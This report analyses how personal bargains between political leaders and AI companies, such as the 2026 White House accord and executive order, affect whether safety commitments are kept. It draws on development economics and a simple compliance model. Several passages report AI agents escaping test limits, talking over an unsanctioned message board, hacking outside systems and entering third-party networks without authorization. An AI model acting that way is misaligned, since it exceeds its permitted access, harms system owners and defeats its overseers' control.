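# Deals between political leaders and AI companies, and whether safety commitments survive them

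## What does it mean to govern companies by deals instead of rules?

Governments direct companies partly by rules and partly by deals. A rule, such as one in a tax code, applies in the same way to every firm in the same circumstances. A deal is treatment specific to one firm, which that firm can influence by what it offers or whom it knows. For example, a minister might grant one carmaker a tax holiday in return for a new factory. A deal that depends on the relationship between particular people, such as a president and a chief executive, is a personalized bargain.

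American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) now relies heavily on deals of this kind. At the federal level, developers' promises about the safety of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) are largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed a set of such promises with President Donald Trump at the White House.

Personalized bargains can look like bribery or lobbying. In bribery, an official takes something for private gain, which is a crime nearly everywhere. A personalized bargain can be legal, and the company may offer something of public value, such as jobs or a promise to test its products. Lobbyists try to persuade officials, often to adopt rules that cover a whole industry. Lobbying becomes more like deal-making when the favourable decision covers only one firm.

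Negotiated rulemaking also involves direct talks between companies and officials. In the United States, an agency convenes a committee of affected interests to draft a regulation, then publishes the draft for comment. The final regulation also binds firms that were not on the committee. In public procurement, the government is buying something. It states what it needs, normally invites competing offers, and signs a contract that courts can enforce. A personalized bargain may lead to a purchase, though, and in practice it can be hard to distinguish from procurement.

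### Rules on paper, deals in practice

The contrast between deals and rules has been most useful in development economics. In *Deals versus Rules*, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2016) used World Bank interviews with 11,150 firms in 34 sub-Saharan countries to try to explain why firms in Africa so often named "policy uncertainty" as an obstacle to growth. They suspected that managers worried less about changes in the law than about how officials would apply the existing law to them.

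The economists define a deal as the implementation of a policy for a specific firm, with a different result than full enforcement or full compliance would have produced. They do not mean the word as a criticism. A deal can involve a bribe or an honest conversation, and it can be an agreement with a president or a local police officer.

In a comparison of 24 countries, the median firm waited one day for an operating licence in Rwanda, four days in Ghana, and 21 days in Zambia and South Africa, the two slowest countries. The medians therefore differed by about three weeks at most. The differences within countries were usually much larger. In the median country, a slow firm (at the 90th percentile of waiting times) waited 46 days longer than a fast one (at the 10th). A quarter of the firms in Zambia and South Africa had their licence within seven days, while a quarter of those in Ghana waited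 fourteen days or longer.

Part of that spread arises because managers misremember how long they waited and some businesses need more scrutiny than others. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues acknowledge this, but also show that where waiting times varied more, firms tended to be less likely to say the rules were applied consistently and predictably.

The law on paper barely predicted what firms reported. The economists compared the firms' answers with *Doing Business*, a World Bank project that recorded how long each procedure should officially take. Official times explained between 0.2 and 1.3 per cent of the variation in firms' answers about licences, construction permits and customs. For construction permits, a hundred extra official days went with fewer than five extra days reported by firms. The two sources do not count exactly the same steps, so the absolute gap between them should be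 read with some caution, but that mismatch is less likely to explain why they are so weakly correlated across countries.

Heavier formal rules also left more room for deals. Even slow firms reported taking about 60 days to start a business, whether the official time was 60 days or more than 200, so the gap between law and practice grew by roughly one day for each extra day the law required. Avoiding the official delays cost firms money, as average bribes were higher in countries with longer official procedures, most clearly for imports.

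Pritchett and Hallward-Driemeier (2010), in *Send lawyers, guns, and money*, explain the mechanism with an experiment on driving licences in Delhi. Most applicants in the control group hired a fixer, and only 12 per cent of them had to take the driving test, against 94 per cent of those who applied alone. If the city added U-turns to the test, drivers might turn no better than before, and the main effect might be to change what fixers charge. Similarly, requiring more safety tests of AI companies might not make their systems safer if a company can make a deal with the examiner.

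Deals also differ in who can get them and whether they hold. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues call a deal open if any firm can get it and closed if only favoured firms can. They call it ordered if it reliably holds and disordered if another official or president may disregard it. The Delhi fixer offers an open, ordered deal. Firms with family ties to Suharto, the Indonesian ruler who fell in 1998, had closed deals that were dependable while he ruled. A firm that takes the president's brother-in-law as a partner may be hurt by that tie under the next president. Personalized deals are closed almost by definition, and they may hold only while the people involved remain in place.

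The study's evidence on deals is mixed. Employment grew faster among groups of similar firms whose managers spent more time with officials. It grew more slowly where that time varied widely from one firm to the next, which suggests that unpredictability hurt growth. These are correlations and don't establish cause. Rwanda is a favourable example. Its leaders went directly to the heads of American coffee buyers, including Starbucks and Costco, and exports rose quickly. But the economists warn that the credibility behind such deals often depends on one regime or person, in this case President Paul Kagame, and that governments find it very hard to transfer that credibility to institutions.

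The magnitudes measured in Africa do not carry over to the United States or Britain. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues regard "rules are the rules" as a fair first approximation in countries with strong agencies, but they allow exceptions, and one closely fits AI. Some policies almost require deals because they either depend on qualities that nobody can verify or pursue goals for which no agreed model exists. The safety of a frontier model is currently close to unverifiable.

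Another difference is that the African firms were mostly bargaining to get around existing laws, while an American AI company that signs a federal safety pledge usually has no equivalent federal requirement to avoid, so the deal stands in for a rule that might have been made.

### What AI companies promise about safety

A safety commitment is a company's promise to test, limit, secure or report on its AI systems to prevent harm. The most common promise is to test a new model before release. Company staff or outside evaluators try to find out whether the model could, for example, help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A company may also promise to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls.

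Other promises concern what outsiders learn. In an outside audit, an independent body checks whether the company's safeguards work. Incident reporting means telling a government or the public when a system has caused harm or nearly done so. Companies also set limits on use, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, and promise to hold customers to them.

All of this is difficult to check from outside. An evaluator needs access to the model, enough time, and often a version with its safeguards switched off, and the company controls all three. An auditor may see only the systems and records that the company opens. A theft of model weights may leave no public trace. When the customer is a military or intelligence agency, secrecy may hide its use of the model. The wording of commitments also makes them harder to check, since a promise of "appropriate" testing sets no threshold for failure.

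Events in 2026 show how unevenly information comes out. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah to Britain's minister for AI, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

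Companies sometimes disclose such failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third-party systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The decisions behind an incident are harder to discover. The victim of an intrusion may notice it, but usually only colleagues know that a warning was disregarded, and they may not talk. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, only a New York Times report revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

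### From a spoken assurance to a statute

If outsiders cannot easily see whether a company is keeping its word, it matters who can demand an answer, and that depends on the form of the promise. The loosest form is a personal understanding, which may be only a spoken assurance. On the day of the September accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, as Basu reported. Companies may plan around such a remark, but they cannot enforce it, and the president can change his mind without legal consequences.

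A signed pledge adds a public text and a list of signatories. The September accord is one example, and the commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 are another. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

A memorandum of understanding is a more formal arrangement, in which a government department and a company write down what they intend to do together, usually adding that the document is not legally binding. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed memoranda with three leading developers in 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came in February, its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*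 (2025) in July, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. OpenAI named its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as the signatories of the July memorandum.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Peter Kyle, Dario Amodei | Peter Kyle, Sam Altman | Liz Kendall, Demis Hassabis |
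| Main safety term | Continued research with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and security risks | Joint work on risks, which "may include" a new information-sharing programme | Priority technical access to frontier models for the institute |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Government purchasing | No prejudice to future decisions | No prejudice to future decisions | No advantage or disadvantage in competitions |

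Access to advanced models is valuable to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies and tests them. The Google DeepMind memorandum is the firmest of the three on access. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, also announced a separate memorandum between the company and the institute on safety research. Safety takes up a small part of the three general memoranda, which mostly concern public services, scientific research, infrastructure and support for British business. A minister who wants those things has some reason to be less demanding about testing, although nothing in the documents shows that any minister has been.

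Loose wording has had consequences. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reported that Onwurah called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the department had run no trials under the memorandum more than seven months after it was announced. The reply covered only trials of the technology, so the institute's research with OpenAI may well have continued. Such agreements have spread nonetheless, and the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic in April.

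An executive order has legal force, but mainly within the government, because it instructs agencies. A later president can revoke it with a signature. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI is an example. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct and as applying primarily to the government.

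Each party to a contract can sue the other, but only over what the contract covers, and outsiders normally cannot sue to enforce it. A memorandum can lead to government work under contract. The British department chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic said the project built on the memorandum of February 2025. The company's safety promises can be enforced through such work only if they are written into the contract.

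A statute and the regulations made under it bind companies that never agreed to them, and only a legislature can repeal the statute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is an example. Codification means turning a promise into a law, regulation or contract that someone other than the leaders can enforce. Britain was still hesitating over codification in October 2026, when *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

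Writing a commitment into law still leaves room for deals. Officials have enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide whether to investigate, charge or penalize a firm, and they can use it to spare a favoured company. We therefore can't predict how a personalized bargain will affect safety from the legal form of a promise alone. Evidence from other countries and industries can help answer three questions: whether firms close to a leader escape penalties that others would face (enforcement), whether bargains with established companies keep competitors out of the market (entry), and what happens to a commitment when the leader leaves office or changes course (stability).

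## Why do leaders and firms bargain, and what holds each side to its word?

Leaders and firms bargain because each controls something the other wants. A president can speed up permits, award contracts, license exports and hold off regulation. AI companies bring investment, growth and technology that governments cannot easily build themselves. On the day of the September accord, Trump praised the executives for a technology that would produce "unbelievable growth", and said they had agreed to help local schools or reduce energy costs to soften opposition to their data centres (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Neither side can sue the other over an understanding like this, so each needs another reason to trust it.

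The leader's promise is hard to trust because a ruler strong enough to grant a favour can also take it back. This is called the commitment problem. As Haber explains in *The Political Economy of Crony Capitalism*, a government strong enough to protect a company's property is also strong enough to take it. The government can promise not to, but an emergency may later give it a good reason to break its word. Investors who foresee this hold back their money, and the government then misses out on growth and tax revenue.

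Some countries solve the problem with limited government, which divides power so that nobody can break a promise alone. Haber's example is the United States, where Congress, the courts, the states and professionally staffed agencies can all obstruct a president who breaks an agreement. Governments that cannot or will not accept such limits often turn to crony capitalism, which Haber calls a second-best solution. They protect only selected firms and make that protection believable by giving powerful people a share of the profits.

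### Sharing the profits in Mexico

Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico for most of the years from 1876 to 1911, took this second route. His administration could not collect enough tax, and Mexico's past defaults made foreign loans hard to get. *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (Wasserman 2005) reviews the explanation that Haber, Razo and Maurer give in *The Politics of Property Rights*. Díaz gave up on protecting everyone's property and protected that of selected investors. Their privileges, often monopolies or near-monopolies, produced unusually high profits, and Díaz used part of the proceeds to win over regional bosses who might otherwise have opposed him. This gave the bosses an income to defend. If Díaz had turned on the investors, he would also have hurt the bosses, who could have retaliated. Haber, Razo and Maurer call such people third-party enforcers.

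Banking is the clearest case. The government gave one private bank, Banamex, a monopoly on issuing bank notes and almost complete control of federal finances, and the bank gave the government a large line of credit. An 1884 law then banned banks without a federal charter from issuing notes. Powerful state governors resisted, above all Luis Terrazas in Chihuahua, and the government eventually shared the privilege with them through an 1897 banking law that let each governor award one bank charter in his state. The charters went to the governors' political allies. After that, a president who robbed the banks would have made enemies of the governors.

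The promises made under Díaz did not survive the revolution that began in 1910. The winning side in the civil war shut two-thirds of the banks and took the metal reserves of several important ones. In the 1920s, new presidents rebuilt the system with new enforcers. In manufacturing, a union federation backed the government in fraudulent elections and against armed rebels. Its members got higher wages and job security, and the manufacturers got tariff protection. According to Haber, many of the favoured businessmen were the same as before.

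Haber, Razo and Maurer conclude that political instability need not stop an economy from growing. Musacchio and Gomez-Galvarriato object that research on the revolution's death toll suggests it did more harm than the book implies. Even if the book is right about growth, a favoured firm is still at risk, because the system of favours may return without restoring that firm's privileges. Haber also argues that even well-connected firms plan for the short term and demand high returns, because a government's promises hold only while that government lasts.

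Haber thought that other branches of government would stop a president from arbitrarily breaking an agreement, but the AI industry depends heavily on decisions that the executive branch can make alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one such decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A company exposed to orders like that has good reason to seek a personal understanding with the president.

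The industry also has something like Díaz's third parties. Rugaber and Weissert report that spending on data centres has lifted the stock market and the investment accounts of higher-income Americans. A president who crippled the leading AI companies would make many of those people poorer, and if the government had bought shares in the companies, it would lose money too.

But all of this protects only the leader's promise to the company. The Mexican governors defended the banks because they earned money from them. When an AI company cuts a safety test short, no powerful group loses income, and shareholders may gain for a while. So the Mexican solution does not help enforce the company's promise to the public. It may do some harm, because people who profit from a company have a reason to want its lapses forgiven.

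### Privileges that keep the peace

*Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) offers a broader theory of such arrangements. In most societies, past and present, several groups have been able to use force. A ruler can give each group a reason to stay peaceful by granting it a privilege, such as control over trade or land, that would lose value if fighting broke out. The privilege is valuable only if other people cannot have it, so the ruling coalition restricts who may enter a business or form an organization. North and his colleagues call the result a limited access order. Personal relationships among the elite hold it together, so the members have to renegotiate whenever one of them dies, falls from favour or gains strength.

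In *Violence and Social Orders*, North, Wallis and Weingast call the older arrangement the "natural state" because most societies have lived under it. They classify the rich democracies as open access orders, where any citizen can form a company, a party or an association. Politicians and businesses there would also like to create lasting privileges, but they usually fail because the people who would lose out can organize against a privilege and new competitors reduce its profits.

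The theory also explains why some promises outlast the people who make them. Only a state that continues regardless of who runs it can commit to supporting a company for ever; a king cannot, because he will die. North and colleagues therefore count lasting organizations among the conditions for moving towards open access, along with the rule of law for elites and central control over the use of force. They give company shares as an example of how personal privileges can turn into general rights. A share is worth more if the next buyer, whether a duke or a merchant, gets the same legal protection as the seller. Elite shareholders therefore had a selfish reason to want rights that did not depend on who held them, and later to extend those rights to wealthy outsiders.

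The framework fits AI only loosely, because American AI companies are not armed factions and nobody is paying them to keep the peace. It is still useful for asking who will oppose a bargain. In an open access order, a bad bargain should provoke opposition from the people it harms, as data centres have done. Rugaber and colleagues describe grassroots opposition from both parties in communities across the country. Neighbours can see a data centre and know whom to blame, but they cannot organize against a weakened safety test that they never hear about. Open politics is therefore likely to correct the visible parts of these bargains sooner than the safety parts.

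### When the investment is in the ground

In Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain, from his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to the host government after the company invests. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain the steps in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a mining company invests, it has the advantage because it can go elsewhere and the host country lacks its skills, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. Profits may turn out larger than expected, and local firms may learn to do the same work. The government then needs the company less and has more to gain from raising its taxes or, at the extreme, seizing the mine.

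Vernon's theory seemed to explain the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and got nothing.

The theory fits industries outside mining and oil much less well. In a 1987 study that Eden and colleagues cite, Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign company owned. He found little sign that foreign manufacturers lost bargaining power over time, particularly in high technology. A study of India from 1973 to 1985 found that companies with more advanced technology were better able to keep their terms. In Mexico's car industry, power shifted toward the foreign companies. The government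 was strongest before the carmakers entered, when they wanted access to its market. The carmakers gained power as they built relationships with local firms, and the promise of more technology kept the government interested. Eden and colleagues conclude that Vernon's pattern is a special case, and that companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies without either side necessarily losing power.

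AI companies look more like Kobrin's high-technology firms than Vernon's mines. Their data centres are as fixed as a mine, but much of their value lies in their staff's skills and in the next model, which the government will want as soon as the present one falls behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that companies, not the American government, currently seem to have the strongest ability to develop powerful AI. It also mentions military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

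*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could instead lose the ability to restrain AI as the economy and the military come to depend on it, investors stake more money on continued progress, and AI companies gain political influence. Barnett describes this as a risk, and he considers company influence reversible but society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse. If he is right, a government that accepts vague promises now, hoping to tighten them later, may have less power to do so by then.

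The June directive is evidence on the other side. The government did not need to seize a data centre to stop Anthropic from selling its best models, because it controlled permission to supply them. American AI companies are also bargaining with their own government. In the 1980s, foreign oil companies helped to defeat a Canadian energy programme by moving their rigs out of Canada and enlisting the American government. An American AI company has no comparable government to defend it against Washington, and would find it hard to move abroad. When Trump suggested that data centres might have to go overseas, he was warning the local communities that opposed them.

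Britain's position is closer to the one Vernon described, because the leading companies it bargains with are mostly foreign-controlled. But its leverage may not grow after they invest, because Britain will still want early access to each new model and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, Washington can withdraw that access within days.

### When would a firm keep a safety promise?

All three theories are mainly about whether a government will keep its word to a firm. The model below is instead about when a firm will keep a safety promise to a leader. It is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

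Suppose a firm earns v per period from its relationship with a leader, through contracts, licences or light regulation. In return, it has promised a safety measure that costs c per period, so it earns v − c if it keeps its promise. If it skips the measure, it saves c that period but risks losing the relationship from the next period onwards.

Next period's earnings, v − c, are worth less than today's because they come later, so the firm multiplies them by a discount factor, d. The firm receives them only if the leader is still in power, which has probability p, so they are worth d·p·(v − c) today. Each later period is worth d·p times the one before it. The total loss over all future periods is therefore d·p·(v − c)/(1 − d·p).

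The firm loses this sum only if two further things happen. Someone has to see the breach, which has probability q, and the leader has to punish it by ending the relationship, which has probability r. The firm complies if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

c ≤ q·r·d·p·(v − c)/(1 − d·p)

Suppose v is 10, c is 2 and d is 0.95. If the leader is secure (p = 0.9), the future relationship is worth about 47 to the firm, which would risk losing it to save 2 by breaking its word. If the leader always punishes a breach that is discovered, a 4 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make the firm keep its word. If the leader is likely to be gone soon (p = 0.4), the future relationship is worth only about 5, and the chance of discovery has to be ten times as high.

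| Leader and safety measure | p | r | c | Lowest q at which the firm complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure leader who always punishes | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Insecure leader who always punishes | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Secure leader who rarely punishes | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Insecure leader who rarely punishes | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2 | None, even if discovery is certain |
| Secure leader who always punishes, costlier measure | 0.9 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |

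The third row matters most for AI because it shows that a bargain protects safety only as far as the leader cares about the safety term. This leader is as secure as the one in the first row, and the relationship is just as valuable, but he punishes only one in twenty of the safety breaches that come to light. The firm therefore complies only if its chance of being found out is at least 85 per cent. It might still keep every other promise it made to him, if he would punish it for breaking them.

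Because q and r are multiplied, better monitoring cannot make up for a leader who does not mind broken commitments. q is probably low today anyway, because outsiders can check so little. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AI laboratories define what safety means in their voluntary commitments and judge whether they have met their own standards. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a state may also lack the technical capacity to verify the systems it uses in areas such as health care and policing.

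The September accord could raise q, since each company is to hire an independent external auditor, but the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump also said that he would name an overseer and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The effect on q depends largely on whether those people can read the audits.

The evidence on r is thinner. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that his adviser David Sacks presented the accord as a success for the president's leadership. A president who has claimed credit for a safety agreement has some reason not to announce that a signatory broke it. The June directive shows that his administration will act harshly against an AI company when it sees a security threat. But the stated concern was what the models could do in cyberattacks, and Woodward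 and Rogoyski do not describe the directive as punishment for a broken promise. A numerical estimate would be falsely precise, but r is plausibly much higher for a model that alarms security officials than for a poorly conducted audit.

### Offering the leader something better

So far the firm could only comply or risk the relationship. In practice it may be able to offer the leader something he likes more than safety, such as a new factory, a cheaper contract or public praise. Suppose that a firm caught in a breach can always repair the relationship with an offering that costs it 3. A breach then puts 3 at risk instead of 47. Because the safety measure costs 2, the firm complies only if the chance of discovery is at least two in three, even under a secure leader who would otherwise always punish. If the offering costs less than 2, the firm will skip the measure even when it is certain to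 be caught.

A firm may give up almost nothing by offering an investment it had already planned. The leader is also content, because he values what he receives more than the safety measure he gives up. The people that measure would have protected lose out, and they had no part in the deal. The companies' promises about schools and energy costs involve benefits that voters notice quickly. Nothing suggests that the executives made these promises in return for leniency on safety, but a politician could easily find them more useful than a thorough safety test.

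If the armed forces rely on a company's models, cutting the company off hurts the government too, so a leader will do it only over something he cares about a great deal. The dependence that protects a high-technology firm from expropriation can therefore also protect it from punishment for breaking a safety commitment.

A leader's preferences can also favour safety. The White House meeting was a response to public fears about AI, and a serious accident could make any president far less forgiving. The first row of the table would then apply, and the leader could enforce a promise without a statute or a court, even if a breach had only a small chance of being discovered. This is the best argument for bargaining, but it depends on the leader continuing to care about safety.

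The model assumes that a firm which complies always keeps its reward, but the commitment problem is that it may not. If the leader also turns on loyal firms in one period out of ten, this has the same effect as lowering p from 0.9 to 0.81. The chance of discovery needed to make the firm comply then rises from about 4 to 7 per cent, so unpredictable leaders get less compliance. The model also assumes that p stays constant, but an American president's term ends on a known date. In the final period the firm has no future dealings with that president to lose, so no amount of monitoring on his behalf will make it comply.

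Firms have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, state laws, their customers and their own fear of an accident. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. The cost c should therefore include only what a firm spends because of the bargain. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had already promised to, so c may be close to zero for those. The companies will probably keep such promises, but the bargain will have changed little.

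Competition raises c, because a company with a rival close behind can lose customers and investors during a month of extra testing. In the last row of the table, tripling the cost of the measure makes the necessary chance of discovery six times as high, because the firm saves more by breaking a more expensive promise and has less to gain from keeping the relationship.

The condition does not include the size of the possible harm. The firm compares only what it would save by breaking a commitment with what it would lose as a result. If two safety measures cost the same, it will therefore skip one that prevents a catastrophe as readily as one that prevents a brief outage, unless the leader punishes dangerous breaches more reliably than trivial ones.

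## How were the American AI bargains of 2026 made?

President Trump's dealings with AI companies in 2026 had three public results: an executive order on advanced models in June, the White House accord in September, and a group of officials, announced in October, to handle the government's relations with the industry. In early December the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, had privately asked companies to pause part of their research. The texts of the order and the accord are public, but the accounts of who drafted the accord, and who talked the president out of signing the order in May, come mostly from anonymous sources and are less certain.

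### The order Trump first refused to sign

The June order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies. The administration, which was fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract at the time, then planned an order that would let the government see such models early.

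Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, he rejected the draft only hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, formerly his AI "czar", raised concerns. BGR does not name a source for this, but its account is compatible with Trump's own explanation, since Sacks may have made the argument about China. If BGR is right, one adviser's objection was enough to stop the order.

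On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version of the shelved AI executive order without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described the shelved draft as "nearly identical" to the signed order. BGR found two notable differences, both in the part about frontier models.

| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
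| Commerce Department's part in the consultations | Through the director of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary, acting through that director |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Some industry officials had wanted the 90 days cut to 14, so the final figure was a compromise that favoured the companies. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed practically the same document. BGR has a commercial interest in how its clients see the order, but the published text supports Cooksey on one point, since it gives the government a process for examining models before release.

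That text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), obliges government agencies, but no company, to act. The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it early.

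The framework allows for at most 30 days of access, and a developer that offered three days, or none, would not be breaking the order. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does, although the press sometimes described the review as a month before public release. The order gives the government no power to delay the release if it finds something alarming, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

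Lawyers nonetheless told companies to take the framework seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that the order, although voluntary in form, built "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models before release, which this administration had not attempted before. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the order could become a basis for firmer federal oversight, and that developers should consider building the 30 days into their release schedules. If developers follow that advice, the review could become normal practice without any rule requiring it.

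A developer deciding whether to hand over a model "voluntarily" also knows that the government can block its exports. The order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the licensing powers that the Commerce Department used on Anthropic that same month.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, told O'Brien that it was a step in the right direction, but objected to the vague criteria for deciding which models qualify and which partners get early access. He thought giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, and named Anthropic as an example. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed the policy, but complained that the administration was redoing something it had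 "hastily dismantled" in its first year. Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office.

### Who wrote the September accord

The administration at least issued the June order itself, but by several accounts the September accord began with the chief executive of a company it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, citing a source familiar with the matter.

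According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), the idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. They sat next to each other at Trump's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, a lunch at the White House on 29 September. Before the lunch, Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Huang helped to gather support for it among the guests.

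Nobody has confirmed this on the record. Two further sources supported Gold's account, and Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting. Two of those five said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. The two outlets may have talked to some of the same people. But Meta declined to comment to Politico rather than deny the story, and Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. The account is probably right in outline, although it remains unclear what Zuckerberg, Huang and the officials each did.

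An executive reportedly wrote the draft and showed it to competitors, and the president signed it about a week after the idea arose. Negotiated rulemaking would have given outsiders a draft to comment on, but none of the accounts mentions anyone outside the industry and the government commenting on this one. The people most exposed to a dangerous model, such as the owners of computer systems it might break into, had no formal way to ask for stronger terms.

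The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, while Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave the keynote at its developer conference the same day. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, and neither Stan nor the other reports give a reason. A statute would have bound both companies without their signatures. No European company signed or was asked to.

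### The four layers of control

Basu describes the accord as one page long, while Mascellino counts two pages including the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes most of the text and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House called it the Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

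Each company agrees to set up four layers of controls and audits. The first is internal controls. The company must monitor a frontier model's capabilities and alignment (how far the model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. This covers areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

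The promise about hacking is the most concrete in the accord because it concerns a result. A company could monitor its models diligently and still break this promise if one of them got into somebody else's network. Outsiders are also more likely to learn that this promise was broken than any other, because the victim might notice. The word "unintended" leaves some room for argument, since the company knows best what it intended.

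An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. Banks have long had a similar arrangement, in which a compliance department checks the people who take the risks. Its weakness is that the checkers work for the same chief executive as the people they check. The accord commits the company to "empower" the team, but does not give the team direct access to anyone outside the company or protect its members from dismissal.

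In the next layer, each company must work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The auditor checks whether the system works as the company designed it, not whether the design is good enough or the model is safe. A company with a weak test for biological risk could still pass the audit by running that test as planned.

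The last layer is an independent committee of the company's board. The people responsible for the other three layers report to it, and it must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. This is the only layer with real power over a release, because a board can, at least in theory, overrule a chief executive. The committee's independence will vary by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, so a committee would find it hard to resist him.

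### What the accord leaves out

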